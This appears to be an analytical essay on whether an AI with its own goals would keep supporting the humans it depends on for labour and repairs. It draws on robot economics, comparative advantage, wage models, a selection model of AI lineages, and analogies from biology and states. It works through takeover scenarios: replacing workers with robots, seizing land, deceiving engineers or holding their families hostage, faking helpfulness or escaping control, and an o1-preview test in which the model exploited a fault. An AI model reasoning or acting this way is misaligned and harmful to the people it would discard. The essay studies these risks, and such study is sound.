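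A robot's working life matters as much as its price. If a $200,000 robot lasts 10,000 hours, it costs $20 an hour before electricity and repairs. If it works half as fast as a person, it costs $40 to do what a person does in an hour. If it lasts only 1,250 hours, which is how long the Figure 02 has run at BMW, the same work costs $320. A $23,000 robot that lasted 10,000 hours and worked at half speed would do it for $4.60, which is less than the hourly wage in many countries, but only if it were capable of the job.

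These lifetimes are invented, and independent evidence is lacking. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* found no peer-reviewed study of whether skilled robot hands pay for themselves, only material from sellers and market analysts. Interesting Engineering cites a forecast that humanoids could pay for themselves in as little as 36 weeks. Relying on that forecast would be unwise, since makers and customers both describe the robots as slower than people.

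For most varied physical work, people are therefore still better value than robots. A fixed machine is often cheaper for a job that never changes, and Kim and colleagues' robot suggests that this is becoming true of some delicate jobs too. Even if robots were faster at everything, an AI can still benefit from trading with people when the robots have more valuable work to do.

### Workers with aims of their own

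Hobson's most distinctive complaint is that human workers are agents. He wrote that they make a nuisance of themselves if you don't treat them right, and sometimes even if you do. Robot makers sell their products with a milder version of this argument. In Instrumental's *Humanoids are Hitting the Factory Floor*, Agility's co-founder Jonathan Hurst claims that customers want "guaranteed labor", without absenteeism or turnover.

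An AI could cope with ordinary absences by employing a few more people. Suppose it has 100 technicians and each refuses to work on 1% of days. If they decide independently, about one is missing on a typical day and the others can cover for him. If they all strike together on 1% of days, the average absence is the same, but the AI has no technicians at all for three or four days a year. People who want the same thing can organise, and this makes their aims more dangerous to an AI than their laziness or bad moods. (Identical robots can also all stop at once, but not to get better terms.)

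But people's aims are also why they can repair and copy themselves "more or less for free", as Neyer put it. People eat, go to the doctor, and raise and teach their children because they want to, and no AI has to organise any of it. An AI with a workforce of robots would have to arrange every repair and replacement, or build robots that did this themselves. Those robots might then have their own goals. If the AI forced people to serve it, it would have to take over much of the work of looking after them.

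Hobson did not think that obedience would save people. In one of his scenarios, the AI releases a hypnotic video, and within hours almost everybody wants to do whatever it asks. It then designs robots that work better than people, and when resources run short it instructs the people to feed themselves into a recycler. The people cause no trouble, but they use resources that the AI could put to better use. The argument assumes that the AI already has superior robots, so it applies at the limit of technology and not to an AI with robots like today's.

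### Why slow robots might be enough

The secretly built robots in Hobson's other scenario are ten times slower than people, so on the energy figures above they would need about as much sunlight as people. The AI would still want them because they would obey it, whereas people might find out about it and attack it.

A slow workforce can grow large if it can reproduce. Suppose building a robot takes 2,000 hours of work at human speed, including all the mining and manufacturing. A robot that is ten times slower would need 20,000 hours to build a copy of itself, or two and a half years if it works 8,000 hours a year. If each robot lasts 60,000 hours, it can build three copies before it wears out, and 1,000 robots would become about half a million by the time a child born at the start turned 25.

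But if each robot lasts only 10,000 hours, it wears out after building half of its first copy, and the robots die out. A robot that works ten times more slowly has to last ten times as long to replace itself, so slowness does matter. The robots also need chips, motors and everything else they can't yet make. Hobson allowed for both problems by assuming that the robots are reliable and that the AI can build up from them. These conditions are the hardest parts of his scenario to achieve, and the factory trials have not shown that any robot meets either one.

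### Whether the replacement is worth building

The force of Neyer's warning against replacing a working supply chain depends on how dangerous the switch would be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that running for a year is worth 1,000 units to the AI, and that robots would save it 60 units a year compared with people. Switching uses 300 units once, and there is a probability p that the switch fails at the start and stops the AI for good. If the AI has T years of work ahead of it, switching is worthwhile when

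60T > 300 + 1,000pT

If p is 1%, the AI gains by switching as long as it has more than six years of work left. If p is 10%, it should not switch no matter how long it has left, because the average loss grows with T faster than the saving does. Even an AI with a million years of work left would gain by switching only if p were below 6%.

Hobson used the AI's long future to argue for replacement. He thought an AI with cosmic ambitions would care much less about time than about risk, since a million years is short on a cosmic scale. This weakens his point about efficiency, because a patient AI would not take a serious risk just to have faster workers. It could keep employing people until its robots were safe to rely on.

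However, keeping people may be risky too. Suppose there is an 8% chance that people will soon stop the AI for good, and that switching to robots would remove this danger. Keeping people would then lose the AI 80T units on average. Even if using robots left the AI 20 units a year worse off than using people, it would accept a switch with a failure risk of up to about 6%, the same limit as before. The AI's choice may therefore depend less on efficiency than on which option it thinks is less likely to destroy it.

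The AI can also reduce the risk of failure by building the robots while people are still at work, so that technicians can keep it running if the robots break down. This gives it a reason to support people while it tests the robots, but also to begin testing long before it could manage without people.

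## Whether gains from trade would protect less productive agents

An AI could gain by trading with people even if its robots were better at everything. This is the standard reply to Hobson's complaint about efficiency, and it is why Hall expected powerful AI systems to behave ethically. It relies on comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to make something rather than on how fast it works. The reply is sound, but it assumes that the weaker party survives and keeps what it owns.

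### An hour of repairs

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or do 100 repairs, while a person can make 1 chip or do 5 repairs. The AI is better at both. But the AI gives up one chip for each repair it does, while the person gives up only 0.2 chips. Both gain if the AI makes chips, the person does repairs, and they trade at any rate between 0.2 and 1 chip per repair.

If the AI pays half a chip per repair, the person earns 2.5 chips for an hour in which he does five repairs, instead of the 1 chip he could have made. The AI would have needed three minutes to do the repairs itself. It can make 5 chips in that time, so it gains 2.5 chips after paying him.

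A single AI could offer little more than 0.2 chips per repair. If many AI systems compete for human labour, the price will probably be close to 1. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, points out that comparative advantage doesn't require both sides to specialise. A trading partner with far more resources makes both goods, and its own opportunity costs then set the price. If the AI systems need a million repairs and people can do only a thousand, the AI systems do the rest themselves, giving up one chip for each, and they will pay people nearly one chip per repair. But an hour of the person's work can never be worth more than 5 chips to an AI that can do the repairs itself.

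People will nearly always have a comparative advantage in something, but it may not be worth much. Suppose the AI improves until it can do 1,000 repairs an hour but still makes only 100 chips. It now gives up 0.1 chips for each repair, which is less than the person gives up, so the person should switch to making chips. Both sides still gain from trade, but the most an hour of the person's work can be worth has fallen from 5 chips to 1.

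### When the land is worth more than the worker

The person also needs food and somewhere to live. Suppose, with the original figures, that the AI could make 8 chips from the land and energy that keep him alive for each hour of work. His repairs in that hour are worth at most 5 chips, so the AI would gain more by taking the land and energy even if he worked for nothing. If it pays him half a chip per repair, it gains 2.5 chips by trading and 8 by taking. Trade is then better for the AI only if taking these resources would cost it more than 5.5 chips, perhaps because the law or the person's neighbours would defend him.

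This doesn't contradict the theorem about comparative advantage, which compares trade with no trade between parties who keep what they own. The theorem does not compare trade with theft, and it puts no lower limit on wages.

The outcome for the person depends on who owns the land. If he owns it and the AI respects this, he can keep living there and sell his repairs. If he rents it, he has to match the 8 chips that the AI could pay, but he can earn at most 5, so he loses his home even though nobody has robbed him. If the AI doesn't respect ownership, he loses the land whether he owns it or rents it.

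In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky gives two examples of gains from trade failing to protect one side. After cars arrived, horses were slaughtered despite comparative advantage, because a horse's work was not always worth the hay it ate. Europeans settling America could have traded peacefully with Native Americans and left them their land, but the land may have been worth more to the Europeans than anything its inhabitants could produce. Yudkowsky thinks the argument from comparative advantage goes wrong by making the simplifying assumption that everyone's labour "just ontologically goes on existing", whether or not anybody feeds the worker.

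Horses never owned their pasture, so their fate resembles that of a tenant whose wages no longer cover the rent. It is a poor guide to what would happen to people with land and savings. Native Americans did have land, and lost most of it to people who could trade with them. Their history is therefore a better test of whether property would protect people from a much stronger AI.

### A gap in the shell

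Yudkowsky mainly argues against the claim that superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than people, would leave the Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. He imagines that they surround the Sun with collectors, and says that leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would lose them about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of their energy. He compares this to about $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, an amount Arnault does not give to everyone who wants it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares made much the same argument in reply to Tipler.

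People might offer to trade for the sunlight, which Yudkowsky compares to selling Arnault a cookie for $77. Even if Arnault values the cookie at more than $77, he won't buy it if he can get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the Earth's sunlight to make something that a superintelligence values more than whatever the superintelligence could make with the same light. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could, and he is probably right at the limit of technology.

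The argument applies only to an AI that always wants more, and Yudkowsky offers several reasons to expect one. He cites a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1-preview model had to break into a program that had failed to start because of a fault in the test. The model found a second fault, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the secret text it had been told to find. The model was persistent, but its task ended once it had the text, so the test is weak evidence that such a system would want all the available sunlight. His argument from competition is better. If an AI were content with the power from one solar panel, its makers would regard it as a failure and build another. Even if most AI systems were content with little, the sunlight would still go to one that wanted more.

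The argument also holds only if the AI does not care about people, a condition Yudkowsky states. The AI would lose so little by leaving the gap that a very slight concern for people would be enough to make it do so. Keeping people alive could take even less energy, since eight billion human bodies at 100 watts each use 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Yudkowsky accepts this, but replies that if we could give an AI such a concern, we wouldn't need to rely on the solar system being large.

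### Ants, and the cost of dealing with people

People who doubt that an AI would trade with us often point out that we don't trade with ants, usually meaning that ants have nothing we want or nothing we couldn't just take. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks this is the wrong explanation. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops and carry glue to cracks we can't reach, and we can't force them to do this work.

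Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if it were sugar. Meat ants can strip the carcass of a 1.5-kilogram animal in about three weeks, or roughly 70 grams a day. She guesses that this is more than the weight of the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, so the ants could clean it for perhaps $5 a day, less than a person would cost. According to Grace, we don't hire ants because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, and because an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes. An AI could talk to us, so the comparison with ants fails on the point that explains why we don't trade with them.

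By Grace's figures, the ants' work is worth more than their food, unlike that of the person in the earlier example. Her argument depends on this assumption as much as on the ants' ability to communicate. If a colony lived where somebody wanted to build a house, its cleaning would probably not be worth more than the site. Grace answers that even a creature with no skills can offer to move out of the way and save us the trouble of killing it. But the creature needs somewhere else to live, and there would be nowhere to go under Yudkowsky's shell. Grace also concedes that we will at some point be less useful to AI systems than ants could be to us if they could talk, but she doubts that this will happen as soon as AI systems become powerful.

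An AI that trades with a person may have to explain the job, check the work and guard against sabotage. In the first example, an hour of the person's repairs is worth 5 chips to the AI, and he gives up 1 chip to do them, so trade creates 4 chips an hour for the two sides to share. The AI can make 4 chips in 2.4 minutes. If it has to spend longer than that managing him for each hour he works, no price will leave both sides better off. So as AI systems become faster at everything else, they will also have to become faster at managing people, or trade will stop benefiting both sides.

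The website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a risk that an AI would face even if it never traded with anyone. Unlike ants, people who remain free might build another superintelligence, and the first would then have to share the universe with it or might lose to it. The AI could prevent this without taking people's land by removing their ability to build AI, but it would then have to keep watch over them.

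### Wages when machines can do all the work

Economists usually leave theft out of their models and ask what people would earn in a competitive market. As long as machines can do only some kinds of work, the outlook for wages is mixed. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages for other work grow faster, because the growing economy still needs people to do it.

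*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as machines take over the work that only people can still do. It divides all human work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity. Machines can do every task below a certain threshold, which rises over time, and only people can do the rest. In the model, automation raises wages at first, because people concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do and the economy needs all of those tasks. Eventually there are too few of these tasks to go around, and some people have to do work that machines can also do. From then on, a worker earns only what it would cost to have a machine do the same work.

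Wages can collapse before machines can do every task. The turning point comes when the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks equals the ratio of capital to labour. In one example, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour, so it reaches this point when machines can do 10/11 of the tasks, or about 91%. Wages begin to fall earlier, when machines can do about 83%, and they drop by about 85%. Rapid saving could delay the fall, because adding machines makes workers relatively scarcer. If people can do tasks of unlimited complexity and automation is slow enough, wages can keep rising forever.

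This optimistic case no longer holds when Korinek and Suh add an input in fixed supply, such as land, minerals or sunlight. The fixed input limits how much capital is worth accumulating, so automation always outpaces capital accumulation eventually. In a simulation where the fixed input receives 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years and fall to the return on capital after 25, even though some tasks always remain for people.

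Restrepo reaches a more optimistic result. He assumes that computers can do any work if they use enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Nobody will then pay a worker more than the cost of having a computer do the same job. In the first example, an hour of the person's repairs would be worth three minutes of the AI's time. As computing power grows, the share of income that goes to wages shrinks toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10¹⁸ operations a second, so eight billion brains perform at most about 10²⁸, while the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴.

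Yet he proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small but representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI, it could produce what it used to produce. If that were more than the group earns in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. No move can do that in a competitive market that is already as productive as possible, so the group must be earning at least its old wages.

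The proof requires that human skill and computing power are the only scarce resources. Restrepo admits that it fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the AI economy for them, like the tenant who could pay 5 chips for land worth 8. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AI would help expand the supply of both, and partly because people own them and would receive the higher rents.

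Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the fixed resources at the centre. He uses a standard formula for total output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ

L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is capital, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. A worker's wage is the extra output from one more worker, aY/L, and the rent on a unit of land is cY/W.

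Suppose c is 0.1, and AI makes labour and capital a thousand times as plentiful while the amount of land stays the same. Wages then fall by about half (1,000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5), while rents rise about 500 times. If technology doubles output, wages return to their old level, but rents double too. The ratio of wages to rents in the formula is aW/cL, which doesn't depend on technology or capital. So however much technology improves, a day's wage rents only a thousandth as much land as before. A worker could still afford to eat if farming came to need only a thousandth as much land, and better technology might achieve part of that.

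Barnett expects technological progress to keep wages up for some time, perhaps for many years after AI can do all work. But he thinks progress must eventually slow, since even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. Once it slows, adding more AI workers lowers wages. If all workers were human, wages couldn't stay below what people need to live, because people would die and the shortage of labour would push wages back up. With AI workers, wages can fall to the cost of running an AI, which may be far lower. Barnett guesses that the chance of wages falling below human subsistence is about one in three by 2045 and two in three by 2125.

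People's preference for human workers might protect some jobs. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and suggest priests and judges as examples. Restrepo is doubtful, and asks whether anyone would deny a sick child a far better artificial doctor for the sake of the human touch. Such jobs depend on customers who prefer human workers and can pay them. An AI that only wants to make paperclips would have no reason to hire a priest, so most of these customers would have to be other people, with income from something besides wages.

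### Living on property instead of wages

If the person in the earlier example owned two plots of land, he could live on one and rent the other to the AI for 8 chips an hour, more than he could earn by working. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect something like this for most people. They agree that wages may fall below subsistence, but they think people will live very well on investments, rents and government payments. They calculate that if American output and tax revenue grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

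Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil compare humanity's future to Qatar, where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce and citizens receive generous pensions. In this comparison, AI systems are the migrants and humans are the citizens. They concede that people with almost no capital might starve, but think this risk is small for citizens of rich democracies, because countries have spent a larger share of their income on welfare as they have become richer. They also point to child labour, which declined as machines made families rich enough to do without it. The three run a company that aims to automate all work, and their essay ends by inviting engineers to join it, so they have an interest in reaching an optimistic conclusion.

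Welfare spending grew in countries where the people who received it, or their relatives, could vote and go on strike. The children who stopped working had parents who loved them, and Qatar's citizens control the state that collects the money. These cases are a good comparison if people own the AI systems and the systems obey them. The comparison is much weaker for an AI with goals of its own, because people's shares and title deeds are then claims on a stronger party that may have no reason to honour them. In his earlier essay, Barnett himself did not rule out people losing their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

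The positions differ less in their economics than in what they take for granted.

| Position | Scarce inputs | Ownership | Cost of dealing with people | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall's argument from trade | Only each side's time | Both sides keep what they own | None | The weaker side keeps its means of living |
| Yudkowsky | Sunlight and land | The AI ignores it | Secondary, but people might build a rival | The AI always wants more and doesn't care about people |
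| Grace | Cheap food, with no rival use for the land | Left open | Decisive for ants, low for people | The work is worth more than the worker's upkeep |
| Korinek and Suh | Land and minerals in one version | Households own everything | None | Machines can do nearly every task |
| Restrepo | Only labour and computing power in the main proof | People own the rest | None | Nothing else is scarce |
| Barnett | Land and energy | The market respects it, though this might not last | None | Technological progress slows down |
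| Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil | Output is plentiful | Respected, with taxes to help the poor | None | People remain in control of the wealth |

Whether people could live on their wages depends mostly on how scarce land and energy become. Their survival depends on ownership, which comparative advantage gives an AI no reason to respect.

These limits on what human work is worth apply only if the AI can do the work itself. The person's five repairs are worth at most 5 chips because the AI could do them in three minutes. If it couldn't do repairs, each one would be worth as much to it as the breakdown it prevented, which could be far more than 8 chips, and the AI would want to keep the person on his land. Gains from trade therefore protect people best while an AI still depends on them, when, according to the support claim, it already has a reason to keep them alive. Hall relied on gains from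 trade to protect people after replacement, when that protection is weakest.

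## What happens to support as an AI learns to maintain itself

Ngo accepted Neyer's argument against an AI killing people suddenly, but he still expected gradual automation, for two reasons. People won't always be the cheapest workers, so machines will take over their jobs by default. Automation also leaves people with less power over the future, which helps an AI whose goals conflict with theirs.

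Neyer doubted that the machines would be cheaper once we count the other things they could be doing, such as building solar panels in space. He agreed that the second reason was "the key to everything", but asked how, without a powerful state, an AI could take power away from people.

### One job at a time

Suppose an AI needs ten kinds of work and can't run if any one of them stops. When robots do nine, the AI still depends completely on the people who do the tenth, but it has lost its reason to support everybody else, except the people those workers rely on.

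Suppose robots can do everything except run the most advanced chip factories, which need 20,000 engineers. If robots also grow the engineers' food and treat their illnesses, the AI depends on only those 20,000 people out of about eight billion. The engineers could still protect others by refusing to work for an AI that starved their parents or their home towns. But they would protect only the people they cared about, and the AI might get around this by deceiving them or holding their families hostage. The support claim could therefore stop applying to most people long before the AI became self-sufficient.

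### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao's model of natural selection shows what happens as dependence gradually weakens. The individual in their model is an AI instance, a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model. Instances that share an inherited policy, such as the copies of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year. An instance's "offspring" are the instances it leaves in the next cycle.

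In a normal cycle, an instance can put all its resources into replication, or it can spend a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as public health. Lo and Zhao call the second choice "aligned", but they use the word only for the instance's behavior, not its goals, so "helpful" is a less loaded name.

In each cycle, there is a probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage at once, because its instances share weights, data centres or power supplies. People then restore some of the instances. They restore a helpful one with probability s and an unhelpful one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their help. If s is 1, they restore every helpful instance and no unhelpful ones. If s is 0.5, they are equally likely to restore either kind. The difference between the two probabilities is r = 2s − 1.

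An instance that people restore leaves h_H offspring after the shock. The lineage's own repairs give every instance another h_A offspring. The ratio h_A/h_H measures how much the lineage can do for itself relative to what people can do for it.

Let f be the share of instances that are helpful, and let m be the number of offspring that an unhelpful instance leaves in a normal cycle. If people offer only restoration, the lineage's numbers change by a factor of (1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H in a shock and m(1 − cf) in a normal cycle. Growth compounds from cycle to cycle, so in the long run selection favours the lineage with the highest average logarithm of growth:

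p log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f·r·h_H] + (1 − p) log[m(1 − cf)]

Setting the slope of this expression to zero and solving for f gives the favoured share of helpful behaviour:

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

The favoured share is 0 if the result is below 0, and 1 if it is above 1. The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which rises when shocks are more common and falls when helping takes more resources. The next term subtracts for people restoring unhelpful instances by mistake, and the last subtracts for the lineage's ability to restore itself.

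If p = 0.02 and c = 0.05, a shock comes once every 50 cycles on average and helping uses 5% of an instance's resources.

| Accuracy of targeting (s) | Self-restoration compared with human restoration (h_A/h_H) | Favoured share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.41 or more | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 28% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 0.775 or less | 0 | 0 |

A lineage can therefore lose all incentive to help while people are still more than twice as good at restoring it as it is at restoring itself. Mistakes and self-restoration also worsen each other's effects. In the table, either one alone leaves the favoured share at 20% or more, but together they reduce it to 3%.

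We can see why a mixture wins by comparing three lineages over 100 cycles with two shocks, assuming perfect targeting, no self-restoration and an h_H of 1. A lineage that never helps dies out at the first shock. One that always helps survives both shocks intact but grows 5% more slowly in each normal cycle. A lineage that is 40% helpful loses 60% of its instances in each shock but grows only 2% more slowly, and it finishes about 3.4 times as large as the one that always helps.

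In this model, dependence alone is not enough to favour helping. If people restore instances at random, the favoured share is zero even for a lineage that would die out without people. A helpful lineage might make people healthier and better at repairs, but its rivals would get the same repairs without having helped.

People can also reward helpful instances in normal times. Suppose each reward is worth a fraction B of an unhelpful instance's normal output. If rB is at least c, selection favours complete helpfulness, however well the lineage can restore itself. If targeting is 90% accurate and c is 5%, a B of 6.25% is enough. This is the most hopeful result in the model for people who face a self-sufficient AI. But they would have to keep handing over an average of between 5% and 6% of an unhelpful instance's normal output per instance, and the total would grow with the AI population.

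### How the incentive to help disappears

A lineage can invest in its own repairs instead of helping people. Each unit of resources it spends on helping earns it r·h_H/c units of restoration after a shock, which is 20 units with perfect targeting (r = 1), h_H = 1 and c = 0.05. Selection favours helping if a unit spent on self-restoration brings 19 units, but favours only self-restoration if it brings 21. The lineage spends 2% of its resources on protection in both cases, but in the second case people get nothing from that spending.

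Population growth can have the same effect without any new technology if people can give only a limited amount of help. Suppose self-restoration starts at a tenth of human restoration and targeting is perfect, so the favoured share is about 30%. When the number of instances doubles, each gets half as much human help and the share falls to 20%. By the time the number has grown fivefold, the share is zero. This applies to technicians and spare parts, which can serve only so many machines, but not to a software patch that works for every instance.

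People may also stop picking out the helpful instances. Checking how an AI has behaved takes effort, while the benefits of its good behaviour may reach everyone. If everyone benefits equally, people who check are worse off than people who don't, and in the model the people who check eventually disappear. With the table's values of p and c and no self-restoration, selection doesn't favour any helpful behaviour unless more than 55% of people check, even if those who check never make a mistake.

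This part of the model is hard to take literally, because it treats checking as a trait that people inherit, and people change their laws and habits much faster than inherited traits change. A government could require every company to check an AI's record before restoring it, and could pay for the checks out of taxes. But free-riding can happen without inheritance, because a company that loses money every hour its AI is down has a reason to restore it immediately and leave the checking to somebody else.

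Even if some helpful behaviour survives, it may not be enough to keep people alive. Suppose a helpful instance adds as much to human population growth as an unhelpful one takes away, and the effect of AI on people increases without limit as instances multiply. At least half of the instances must then be helpful for people to survive, but the highest share in the table is 40%. If the AI population could outgrow the human population without human help, people would die out even though many instances were still helping them.

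Lo and Zhao tested how demanding this requirement is by drawing 400,000 random combinations of values, all with no self-restoration. The favoured share was high enough in only 2.4% of them. Adding a normal-time reward with a B of 20% raised that figure to 36.4%. When they set self-restoration at a tenth of human restoration, selection favoured no help at all in 95% of the combinations. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration and have no record of shocks from which to estimate p, so these percentages are not forecasts.

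Complete dependence gives people some protection even when AI systems do more harm than good. In the model, AI can't drive the human population to zero if a lineage can't restore itself and people's ability to restore it shrinks with their numbers. In one simulation, the helpful share was 20%, too low to sustain people. As their numbers fell, each shock cut the AI population more deeply until it collapsed, and then people recovered.

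This feedback would not help the people who died before the recovery. It also works only if the harm is slow. An AI that killed everyone within a week, by mistake or because it misjudged its own needs, would break down only after they were dead.

When AI systems can restore themselves, the outcome can depend on luck. Lo and Zhao simulated 1,000 sequences of shocks from the same starting point, with a growing human population that slowly got better at restoring AI systems. In 52% of the sequences, the favoured share rose above what people needed within ten human generations. Early shocks improved people's chances by slowing the growth of the AI population.

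For now, people have a more direct influence because they decide which AI systems to deploy. They can hold back systems that seem unhelpful, but too harsh a penalty can make faking helpfulness work better than being helpful. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, checks go wrong 10% of the time, and an instance uses 10% of its resources to be helpful, 15% to fake it or 20% to escape human control. Selection favours real helpfulness only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's offspring. Ignoring people works better if the penalty is smaller, and faking works better if it is larger, because even a helpful instance then loses too much when people misjudge it.

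If people make AI systems helpful by controlling them, that helpfulness may wear away after control ends, but perhaps slowly. In three simulated cases, the average helpful share stayed at 87% or more over the first human generation, although selection favoured only 20% to 48% in the long run. Getting close to the long-run share typically took 12 to 45 human generations. People who saw AI systems behaving well soon after gaining independence would therefore learn little about how the systems' successors would behave.

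### From lineages to an AI that plans

The lineages in the model don't understand that they need people, but the AI Neyer and Hobson were arguing about does. In one respect, such an AI has a stronger reason to provide support. Suppose it could spend 5 units on its technicians' health and get 20 units' worth of extra repairs. If it is the only AI they work for, it gains 15. If it shares the technicians equally with nine rivals, it gets only 2 units of repairs and loses 3. Lo and Zhao's finding that untargeted help never survives depends on this kind of competition, so it doesn't apply to a single dominant AI.

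The effect of self-restoration carries over because human repairs are worth less to an AI once it has another way to recover, whether or not it plans. An AI that plans might also switch from humans to robots earlier than a lineage would, because it can invest in robots before they become the better option.

The mixture of helpful and unhelpful behaviour probably doesn't carry over to a single AI that controls all the instances, because people who knew about that control would be unlikely to give the helpful 40% separate credit. Lo and Zhao also analyse lineages whose instances all act together, and find that selection favours either complete helpfulness or none. With the table's values of p and c and perfect targeting, it favours complete helpfulness only while self-restoration is below about 9% of human restoration, instead of 41%. With no self-restoration, targeting has to be more than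 about 92% accurate for selection to favour complete helpfulness.

Selection favours lineages that survive in the long run, but an AI that plans might instead aim for the largest average number of instances. With perfect targeting, no self-restoration, an h_H of 1 and 1.5 offspring in a normal cycle, a lineage that never helps has the highest average. It has an 87% chance of dying out within 100 cycles, but the few such lineages that escape every shock become enormous. An AI that cared only about the average would accept that risk and neglect its suppliers.

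The biggest difference is how quickly support can end. A lineage stops being helpful only as less helpful instances outnumber the others, while an AI that helps people because it needs them can stop as soon as it no longer needs them, as Bostrom warned about instrumental values in general. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection pressures or influence the institutions that judge them.

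### Selection for what machines need

Selection might also act on the machinery itself. The substrate-needs convergence argument starts from the fact that an AI can't maintain itself for long without making its own spare parts. Its working parts then include mines, chemical plants and chip factories, and they keep changing as it replaces old equipment and learns new code. Each part has side effects on its surroundings. If some of these make it easier to produce more parts of the same kind, those parts will become more common, even if the AI never planned this.

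The next step in the argument is that people and hardware need different conditions. Human bodies need temperatures within a narrow range, whereas hardware is made of chemically inert material that tolerates a much wider one. Proponents conclude that self-maintaining machinery would gradually change the planet to suit itself until people could no longer live there. They don't think the AI could prevent this by checking its parts, because harmful variants that the checks missed would still spread. One estimate is that people would be extinct in under 500 years.

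Microsoft's sealed container off Orkney is a small example of how the needs of hardware and people differ. The dry nitrogen inside may have protected the servers, but people can't breathe it. Microsoft only had to change the air inside the container, though, and an AI could often meet its hardware's needs in the same way, by enclosing the hardware.

The argument also needs parts that vary and pass their variations on. Cooling pumps don't meet this condition, because a factory makes them from a design and the AI can check each new pump against it. Selection is easier to imagine in software, which can copy itself and change as it learns. The conclusion that extinction is inevitable is therefore much too strong without evidence that harmful variants would spread faster than the AI could correct them. A more modest version is believable: once machines make their own parts, their upkeep no longer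 depends on the farms, clean water and breathable air that keep their human repairers alive, so it would do nothing to preserve these things.

### How partnerships end in nature

Biologists have studied what happens when one partner can do without the other. A mutualism is a relationship between two species that benefits both. For example, many plants supply sugar to fungi in their roots and get nutrients from the soil in return. *Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) describes three ways a mutualism can break down: one partner starts to exploit the other, switches to a new partner, or abandons the relationship.

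*Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown* identifies about 25 separate occasions on which seed plants completely lost their partnership with fungi. The loss was stable only where the plants had other partners in their roots or another way to get nutrients, which correspond to the second and third routes. This resembles the replacement claim, in which robots correspond to the plants' new partners and self-repair to their other ways of getting nutrients.

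A partner can also suffer without being abandoned. *Nutrient loading alters the performance of key nutrient exchange mutualisms* (Shantz, Lemoine and Burkepile, 2016) combined the results of many studies of how extra nutrients from outside affect partnerships on land and in the sea. Almost always, the photosynthetic partner, such as a plant or an alga, gained at the expense of the other. Similarly, an AI's human suppliers might become worse off when the AI gets a second source of repairs, even if it still employs them.

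It is less clear how often mutualisms break down. Species that depend on a partnership seem to have rarely given it up, and biologists have found surprisingly few parasites whose ancestors were mutualists. *Concurrent ecological and evolutionary processes contribute to mutualism breakdown*, which concerns legumes and their root bacteria, notes that some of the processes involved are hard to measure in nature. A species that abandons its partner too early may also die out and leave no trace, so the ones we can observe would be those that had an alternative. The overall rate matters less here than whether species that depend less on their partners return to autonomy more often, a prediction that Chomicki, Kiers and Renner consider in *The Evolution of Mutualistic Dependence*.

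The apparent rarity of breakdown is not very reassuring about AI, because a plant can't prepare to leave its fungus. The plant has to acquire a substitute through mutations that are useful at every stage, whereas an AI could build and test a substitute for its suppliers while they were still working.

Yucca moths show how a species can exploit a partner it can't live without. The moths pollinate yucca flowers and lay eggs in them, and their larvae eat some of the seeds. If no moths pollinated the flowers, there would be no seeds and the larvae would starve. Yet some species lay their eggs without pollinating, presumably because other moths still pollinate the flowers. An AI could similarly neglect the suppliers it needs if it expected other AI systems or governments to support them.

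An experiment with bacteria raises a problem for Lo and Zhao's idea that shocks encourage helpfulness. In *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium*, researchers stressed bacteria that needed each other's amino acids to survive. The partnership broke down, and the paper suggests that becoming autonomous may be the best response to stress when a partnership limits both sides' ability to adapt.

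The stress in the experiment threatened both partners. In Lo and Zhao's basic model, a shock hits only the AI and leaves people able to repair it, as a faulty software update would. A war or a long power cut would probably harm those people too, and would give an AI a reason to stop relying on them.

### States that don't need their citizens' taxes

States are a closer comparison than fungi, because they depend on people and can plan to depend on them less. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, work, staff offices and serve in the army. Following the historian Charles Tilly, the paper says this need encouraged states to educate people and give them political rights. Elections matter too, but the state's need for cooperation may matter more, since no state could collect taxes or keep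 order if it had to force everybody all the time.

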